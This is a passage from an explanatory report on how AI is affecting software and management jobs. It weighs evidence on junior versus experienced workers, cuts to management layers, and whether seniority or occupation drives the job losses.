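The strongest objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns junior staff. If AI reduces the work of execution, it most threatens people who mainly execute, and in software these are mostly juniors. A company could keep every engineer who decides and delivers, lay nobody off, and still need far fewer graduates. The payroll records fit this pattern closely. The claim that deciding and delivering will resist automation is also a forecast, and AI has already taken over much of the code review, which is part of delivery, at the company He and colleagues studied.

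Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably argue that cheaper execution could lead companies to start more projects, each of which needs people to make decisions and deliver it. They are therefore cautiously optimistic about demand for software engineers, but they expect individual careers to be rocky.

### Cuts to management layers

Many middle managers mainly coordinate the people who execute, passing on decisions and collecting progress reports. This work shrinks if there are fewer people to coordinate or if software does the reporting. These managers may therefore be no safer than developers, even if deciding and delivering are the safe parts of knowledge work and managers do less of the execution.

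Companies have been cutting these jobs. Intuit's chief executive said the company's layoffs targeted "coordination-heavy roles" and removed excess layers of management, but he denied that AI was the reason. Dorsey said AI was allowing Block to work with "smaller and flatter teams", but Block's financial troubles are enough to explain its cuts. Companies also removed management layers long before generative AI, often to save money after fast growth.

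None of the employment studies in this section tracks middle managers separately, so nobody can check the announcements against payroll data as they can for young developers. In *Workforce in motion*, the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) names management, healthcare and construction as fields where much of the next decade's job growth could occur. It expects most losses in office support, sales and transport. The management forecast covers a very broad group and could be right even if companies cut team managers while adding other kinds.

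AI could also reduce the number of managers without doing any of their work. Suppose a company has 100 developers and one team leader for every ten. If slower hiring reduces that to 80 developers, the company needs eight team leaders instead of ten. A study that measured only whether AI was doing managers' tasks would miss the two lost jobs.

### Seniority or occupation

Comparing developers with managers partly means comparing younger workers with older ones, because people can become developers straight from university, while most managers get the job through promotion. Suppose juniors make up 25% of developers and 5% of managers, and AI eliminates 20% of junior jobs in both occupations and no senior ones. Employment then falls by 5% among developers and 1% among managers. Developers would look five times as vulnerable, even though AI affected juniors in both occupations equally.

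Amodei's best-known forecast about jobs, made in May 2025, was that AI could eliminate roughly half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

The payroll data show a clearer difference by seniority than by occupation. Employment grew for experienced developers, whose occupation is among the most exposed, and fell for young marketing and sales managers, whose occupation is less exposed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that this is because young workers rely more on codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures and AI can reproduce well, while experienced workers have more tacit knowledge. In the August 2026 data, employment fell among young workers in occupations that depend on codified knowledge and rose among experienced workers in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge.

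This theory matches METR's first trial, in which AI helped developers least on the code they knew best. It also explains why experience protects workers less in occupations where few people have degrees. Exposed workers in those occupations did worse than less exposed ones up to the age of 40, possibly because experience adds less in those jobs.

A simpler explanation is that experienced workers already have jobs. When a firm needs fewer people, the cheapest response is to stop hiring, which hurts people looking for work, most of whom are young. If this is right, experience protects workers only while they keep their jobs, and a senior developer who loses a job would struggle as much as a graduate.

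The hiring evidence is divided between these two explanations. Massenkoff and McCrory found that workers over 25 were starting jobs in exposed occupations as often as before, which suggests that experience itself helps. Learning News, citing the data firm Revelio Labs, reports that American employers have cut hiring for junior white-collar roles more than for mid-level and senior ones. But researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cited by Frank and colleagues, found that postings for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations fell at similar rates.

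To separate seniority from occupation, researchers would need to compare junior developers, senior developers, new managers and experienced managers. The payroll records contain ages and job titles, so they could support part of this comparison, but age is a poor measure of seniority for managers because a 40-year-old may have managed people for one year or for fifteen.

Most engineering managers start as engineers, so the two jobs are also connected. The Burning Glass researchers warn that young workers could miss out on the experience they need to advance. A company that halves its graduate hiring in 2026 will have fewer people with ten years' experience in 2036 to design its software and run its teams.
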